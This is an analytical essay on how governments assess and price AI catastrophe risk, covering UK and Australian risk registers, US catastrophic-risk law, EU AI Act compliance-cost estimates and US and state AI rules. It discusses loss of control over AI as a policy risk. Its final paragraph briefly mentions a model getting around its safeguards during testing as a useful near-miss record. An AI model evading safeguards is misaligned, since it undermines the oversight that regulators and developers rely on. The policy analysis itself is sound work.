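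In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not answer yes or no in his reply of 25 February, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). He said the government already treats AI as a chronic risk and that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which "includes AI-loss-of control scenarios". He gave no probability or impact for these scenarios.

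Five months later, the government's guide still classed AI as a chronic risk. The new entries it describes include cyber attacks on water and data systems, a large IT failure, interference in democracy and damage to the gas network. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* adds attacks on police communications, and none of these is a loss-of-control scenario.

Uncertainty alone doesn't explain the omission. The House of Lords Library calls the likelihood and impact of loss of control uncertain, but the same is true of a pandemic caused by a pathogen nobody has identified, and the government gives that a 5% to 25% chance over five years. Officials can base the pandemic figure on earlier pandemics, whereas for loss of control they would have to rely on tests of AI systems, a few small incidents and expert judgement.

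Ministers have since discussed the danger more openly. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release from 12 October, says new cyber security law might address the risk of loss of control. It also announces work on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He attributed this view to the government's AI Security Institute but said the institute was not certain of it.

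### Assessments in other countries

An Australian study shows what AI entries in a UK-style register might look like. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes how 64 experts in AI and governance applied the UK method to five dangers. They considered the next five years and counted any event that caused more than nine deaths or $20 million in damage.

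The experts estimated a 40% to 50% chance of harm from AI that helps people build weapons or carry out advanced cyber attacks. If such harm occurred, they expected 201 to 1,000 deaths, or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage, in Australia each year. They estimated a 10% to 20% chance of harm from a loss of control over AI. Between 78% and 93% of them, depending on the danger, considered the government's current measures inadequate.

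The article compares loss of control with the UK's pandemic entry in both likelihood and consequence, but the two likelihoods measure different things. The UK figure is the chance of a severe pandemic that makes half the population ill, while the Australian figure is the chance of any loss of control that kills ten people. The study shows that experts can fill in the UK's form for AI, although specialists who choose to study AI risk may be more worried about it than others.

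The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers human extinction and events that could seriously set back civilization worldwide. It requires estimates of their likelihood and consequences over 30 years, a far longer period than the UK register uses. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes the law, the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, lead the assessment and must update it every ten years.

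Researchers at RAND produced the first assessment in 2024. Henry Willis, who led the work, had co-written the earlier study of break-even analysis for the US border-document rule. The team covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, sudden climate change and AI. It could use physical evidence to estimate how often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt, but it had no comparable evidence for AI. It described AI largely as a technology that could make other catastrophes more likely or more severe.

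Congress therefore brought extinction within the scope of an official assessment, but an agency still could not take from RAND's work the probability that the example rule needs. A ten-year update cycle is also slow for AI, since an assessment made in 2016 would have been out of date long before 2026.

Switzerland comes closer to a cost-benefit format. Its civil protection office converts deaths, injuries and other damage into francs and plots the total against how often each event is likely to happen, so an economist can calculate an expected yearly loss. But the office describes a significant, a major and an extreme version of each hazard. It normally calculates the risk only for the major one, which leaves the worst cases out of these calculations too.

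### The criticisms and the defence

In a 2023 article in *Risk Analysis*, New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson made the main published case against leaving the largest risks out of national risk registers. They ranked a set of sample risks under different time horizons, discount rates, scenarios and decision rules. The ranking changed with these assumptions, which governments rarely explain or justify. Boyd and Wilson also found that global catastrophes, though absent from registers, deserve far more attention, even if an analyst discounts the future heavily and counts only people alive today.

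A register's scores can hide large differences in expected deaths. For example, a 10% chance of a flood that kills 500 people means 50 expected deaths, while a 0.1% chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people means 1,000. On the UK scales, the flood scores 4 for likelihood and 4 for deaths, and the AI disaster scores 1 and 5. Multiplying the scores, as many users of risk matrices do, gives 16 for the flood and 5 for the AI disaster, so the flood ranks higher even though the AI disaster has 20 times the expected deaths.

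Boyd and Wilson want governments to publish their assumptions and discuss them with experts and the public, partly because the estimates are so uncertain. They do not claim to know the true probabilities themselves. An AI entry would benefit more from this scrutiny than a flood entry.

The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the UK method for the government and published its findings in 2023. It criticized the method for relying on a single scenario for each risk, and recommended using several, paying more attention to how one failure causes another, and involving more outside experts.

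The UK's 2017 risk register put the worst case for a new infectious disease at up to 100 deaths, but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Officials had considered a disaster of that size in a separate influenza scenario, which allowed for up to 750,000 deaths, but they had not prepared for testing and tracing on the scale that Covid required. In 2024, the public inquiry into the pandemic recommended that the government stop relying on single scenarios. The government says it now uses more varied ones.

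The register can be defended as a planning tool. The government says its scenarios are meant to represent the range of possible emergencies, not to predict them, so that officials can prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. A hospital needs the same backup generator whether a storm, a human hacker or an AI agent cuts off its electricity. Excluding remote extremes also keeps local planners from buying equipment for events they could do nothing about.

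This justifies leaving extinction out of an emergency plan, since nobody would be left to carry the plan out, but it is a poor reason to ignore extinction when deciding about prevention. The register's critics mostly worry that officials use one document for both. The defence is also weaker for AI disasters that people could survive. The Cabinet Office says an incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and that responding to one will take new expertise, so general preparations would help but would not be enough.

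Adding loss of control to the register would not guarantee good preparation. Severe space weather has long been on the register, yet the National Audit Office's *The UK’s resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that central government did not fully understand how different sectors would respond to it, and that officials had done only limited testing of response plans.

### Turning an entry into a cost-benefit input

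To use a register entry in an appraisal, an analyst would have to replace its single scenario with several that don't overlap and include the excluded extremes. Each scenario would need a specific probability instead of a band, with all the probabilities covering the same period, and a monetary estimate of the loss, with no cap on the amount. The analyst would also have to estimate how much the proposed rule would change each probability, which no register includes.

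Suppose a UK rule on AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure costs £200 million over five years. The figures below are invented and value each death at £2 million:

| Outcome | Chance in five years | Deaths | Economic damage | Expected loss | Share of the risk the rule removes | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate attack | 10% | 100 | £500 million | £70 million | 20% | £14 million |
| Reasonable worst case | 2% | 2,000 | £20 billion | £480 million | 20% | £96 million |
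| Extreme attack | 0.05% | 1 million | £1 trillion | £1.5 billion | 10% | £150 million |
| Total | | | | £2.05 billion | | £260 million |

A register would normally contain only the middle outcome, which puts the rule's benefit at less than half its cost. Adding the moderate attack raises the benefit to £110 million, which is still less than the cost. The benefit exceeds the cost only when the analyst adds the extreme attack, which is the least likely of the three but accounts for almost three-quarters of the expected loss.

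The result then depends on the probability of the extreme attack, for which there is the least evidence. The rule's benefits equal its costs when that probability is 0.03%. This is well inside the lowest likelihood band, so an official who gave the extreme attack a likelihood score of 1 would still not know whether the rule was worthwhile.

The government could collect better figures without starting a new process. The experts who challenge each entry could also estimate the chance of an outcome ten or a hundred times worse than the reasonable worst case, and how much the main policy options would reduce that chance. They would disagree about AI as widely as the experts in published surveys do. But the government could publish the range, and a department proposing an AI rule would have to explain why it had chosen a figure near the top or the bottom.

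## What impact assessments of actual AI rules have counted

Officials who assessed actual AI rules have mostly estimated what companies would pay to comply or what the state would pay for enforcement. Several of these rules exist to prevent catastrophes, but the danger usually appears in a legal definition or a statement of purpose, with no estimate of how likely it is or how much it would cost.

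### The cost figures for the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the original proposal compared several ways to regulate AI, from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system. The Commission preferred binding requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as AI used as a safety component in a product, with voluntary codes of conduct for everything else.

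To estimate the cost, the Commission multiplied the hours each requirement would take by a standard wage. It assumed an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop:

| Requirement | Cost per AI system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | €2,763 | Developer |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Developer |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Developer |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Developers who don't already follow normal practice |
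| Human oversight | €7,764 | User |

For a developer that follows normal business practice, the Commission counted only the first three rows. It assumed that developers would do about a third of this work anyway, which left a cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per system.

Choices like these affect the total far more than wages or hours do. The Commission's highest forecast for AI investment in the EU in 2025 was about €65 billion. On that forecast, the same unit costs give very different totals:

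| What the analyst counts | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| All five requirements, for every AI system | €11 billion |
| The first three requirements, for every AI system | €4 billion |
| The same, minus work developers would do anyway | About €3 billion |
| The same, for high-risk systems only | €100 million to €500 million |

The last row is the Commission's estimate for the binding part of its preferred option. It depends on a guess that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. Checking that developers comply would add about €100 million.

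The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a much higher estimate, claiming that the AI Act would add 17% to all AI spending and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), a research institute that worked on the Commission's supporting study, called this factually incorrect.

The claim probably came from the Commission's own numbers. The costs of the five requirements add up to €29,277, which is 17% of €170,000. The higher forecast for AI investment from 2021 to 2025 totals €182 billion, and 17% of that is about €31 billion. The think tank therefore seems to have applied every requirement to every AI system and ignored existing good practice. If only 5% to 15% of systems are high-risk, the same method gives €1.5 billion to €4.6 billion over five years.

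Critics had a better case on quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to check its products. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's study, said his figure included the cost of such a system, which can run to hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already have one, so including its cost would be "misleading".

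Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that this cost would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized company by 40%. He assumed a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, which implies a cost of €400,000, more than twice the cost of developing the average AI system. The Commission's reply is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, which already needs a quality management system to sell its products, but less convincing for a start-up selling its first AI tool.

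Haataja and Bryson (2021) point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission's impact assessment left out some cost categories that its supporting study had included. They advise readers to treat the two documents as separate sources.

Both sides in this dispute were arguing about compliance costs. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that the supporting study calculated only these costs, and that most analyses of AI regulation also focus on them. An analysis limited to compliance costs omits the costs that companies pass on to consumers, the effect of banning some AI systems, and any change in public trust.

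### How the Commission weighed safety

The European Commission discussed safety, rights and trust in words and scored options from zero (no better than existing law) to three pluses (much better). It judged its preferred option better than existing law at keeping AI systems safe and lawful, and it judged requirements for every AI system much better than existing law on the same measure.

It rejected the safer option because the cost, including verification, would rise to between €4 billion and €6 billion, and because most of the additional systems did not depend on public trust. That decision may have been right, but rating the extra safety with a plus sign doesn't show whether it was worth several billion euros.

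The Commission did not always try to balance costs against benefits. It accepted that a rule against discrimination might make some recruitment software unprofitable, and wrote that the right to non-discrimination would then take priority over the lost business.

The assessment cites a study for the European Parliament, which estimated that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and create 4.6 million jobs by 2030. The estimate compares a common framework with separate national ones, so it mainly measures the value of having the same rules across the EU and gives little guidance on how strict those rules should be.

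In the Commission's impact assessment, the chapters on the problem, the impacts and the comparison of options do not mention catastrophic harm. The Commission's examples of safety risks are a medical device that misdiagnoses patients, a self-driving car confused by an unexpected road situation, and an industrial robot that hurts someone. It comes closest to a larger disaster when it mentions software that manages critical utilities.

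A rough break-even calculation suggests that including a catastrophe would not have changed the decision to regulate. At the top of the Commission's range, compliance and verification cost about €600 million a year. At an assumed €3 million per death prevented, the Act would justify that cost if it prevented 200 deaths a year among 450 million residents, or if it cut the yearly chance of a disaster that killed all of them by 1 in 2.25 million.

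However, including a catastrophe in the assessment could have changed which AI systems the Act covered. The Commission classified systems by their intended purpose, which is the same for a chatbot whether or not it can explain how to make a biological weapon. The Commission's main requirement for an ordinary chatbot was that people should know they were talking to a machine.

### Later changes to the Act

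The European Parliament and the EU's member states added duties for general-purpose AI models while negotiating the AI Act. The final Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The parts of the Act most relevant to a catastrophe require that developer to test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

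The 2021 estimates are of little use for assessing them. They describe an average system that costs €170,000 to develop, whereas training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions. Applying the Commission's figure of 4% to 5% of development costs to a €200 million model would give €8 million to €10 million, but nothing suggests that the cost of safety testing rises in proportion to the cost of training.

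EU procedure also makes it easy to add duties without estimating their effects. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence* gave the Commission's draft a positive opinion on its second submission. The board reviews the Commission's work but not later amendments by other institutions. Under a 2016 agreement, Parliament and the Council assess the impact of their own substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary.

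In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the EU AI Act and delay some of its requirements, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It published a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment. The Commission said in its announcement that lighter requirements for smaller companies, including simpler technical documentation, would save at least €225 million a year.

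Delaying rules looks better than it should when the original assessment put no monetary value on the harm they prevent. By the 2021 assessment's figures, postponing the high-risk requirements by a year would save companies €200 million to €600 million. The assessment has no monetary estimate of any deaths, injuries or discrimination that the delay would allow, so they can't be subtracted from the savings.

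### Two rules from the US Commerce Department

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report on their most advanced AI work. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have covered large training runs and large computing clusters. Companies above certain thresholds would have had to notify the government every quarter, according to AGORA's online summary of the same title (2024).

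The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposal would require companies to spend about 5,000 hours a year in total on paperwork, or $750,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. It described the benefits in words, saying the reports would help ensure that AI systems were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried a limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or other groups. The proposal's definition of a covered model went beyond these risks to include models that could help people build biological weapons or could evade human control.

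The costs are so low that preventing one death every 13 years would justify the rule, so the missing benefit estimate hardly matters. Reports save lives only if officials read them and can act on them, but a full cost-benefit analysis might well have cost more than a year of reporting. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

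The second rule could have had much larger effects. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, expanded export controls on advanced computer chips and introduced controls on the weights of some AI models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The bureau said these controls were necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* describes a cap of 50,000 advanced chips per country for many buyers outside allied nations, and says countries could double their cap through an agreement with the US government.

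A full analysis of this rule would have to include lost chip sales, slower AI development in other countries, and the chance that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. To measure the benefits, it would have to estimate how much the controls reduced the risk that a hostile government or terrorist group could use advanced AI.

US law requires less analysis of export controls than of most other rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the bureau issue them without publishing a proposal for comment. The bureau then also doesn't have to analyze effects on small businesses, because that duty applies only when an agency has to publish a proposal. Critics therefore have no draft estimate to challenge before the rule takes effect.

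The White House can still review such a rule. Executive Order 12866 exempts rules on military and foreign affairs functions from this review, but not rules on exports of non-defense goods. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that the follow-up to the diffusion rule reached OIRA on February 26, 2026.

By then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had long since abandoned the original rule. The rule took effect on publication, but the bureau gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau then told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, including the requirements due to begin on May 15, 2025. Companies never had to follow its main provisions, so no one can check estimates of its costs or benefits against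 experience.

### State laws and the state budget

State legislatures can regulate AI without any cost-benefit analysis. The presidential orders that require one apply only to federal agencies. California requires an economic assessment when a state agency proposes a regulation with an impact of more than $50 million in a year, but this requirement does not apply to bills.

Bills normally get a fiscal analysis, which estimates their effect on public budgets. In California, the appropriations committees of both houses do this analysis, and the Assembly's committee sets aside bills that would cost the state more than $150,000 a year and decides on them separately. In New York, a bill's sponsor attaches a memo with a section on fiscal implications. In Illinois, where legislators have considered a frontier AI bill called SB 315, the Fiscal Note Act calls for an estimate of how a bill would change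 state spending and revenue.

The work a law creates for the state can be quite different from its main effects on society. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state would have to pay for the planning group, enforcement and staff to handle the reports. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also included CalCompute.

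Suppose a state law had the same effects as the example rule, costing companies $100 billion and producing a safety benefit of $340 billion. If the state needed 100 officials at $200,000 each to enforce it, a fiscal analysis would show only a cost of $20 million a year. A weaker law that needed 200 officials would look twice as expensive.

This is a sensible way to prepare a budget, and legislators can consider wider effects in hearings and debates. But supporters of an AI law should not treat a low fiscal cost as evidence that the law costs society little, nor should opponents assume it has no benefits because the estimate leaves them out.

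The laws themselves define the disasters they are meant to prevent:

| Bill or law | Deaths or serious injuries | Or damage |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 people | At least $1 billion |

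Each definition also requires that an AI model contributed to the harm in particular ways, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. New York's thresholds for deaths and for monetary damage are equal if each death is valued at $10 million. California's SB 53 sets a lower threshold for deaths, since 50 deaths at that value come to $500 million. Neither law has a higher category for much larger disasters, so an incident that kills 101 people and one that kills everyone meet the same definition.

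### Why officials define the danger but don't price it

Legislators who define a catastrophe and require companies to guard against it have already decided that prevention is worthwhile, so their staff have to estimate only what the law will cost the state. UK departments often assess defense spending in a similar way.

Costs are also much easier to estimate than harms. The Commission could take wages from official statistics and hours from a standard reference table, but it had no similar table for harm. It wrote that the size of the risks to fundamental rights was difficult to quantify, although courts had already ruled on several cases. For an AI catastrophe, there are no cases to draw on. Officials could still have published a range or a break-even figure, as the Coast Guard did for its cybersecurity rule.

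Timing made the problem worse. The Commission finished its assessment in April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The surveys that give separate figures for different kinds of AI catastrophe also came later. Officials who prepared the diffusion rule in the last days of the Biden administration had more evidence but little time to use it.

The EU's plans for monitoring the Act would supply only some of the missing evidence. The Commission proposed counting serious incidents and breaches of rights, both in total and as a share of the AI systems in use, and reviewing the law after five years. That would produce good figures for common failures but very little evidence about catastrophes, as with any rule against a rare disaster. Records of near misses, such as a model that got around its safeguards during a test or an attack that failed at the last step, would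 be more useful because officials could use them to estimate how often each safeguard fails.
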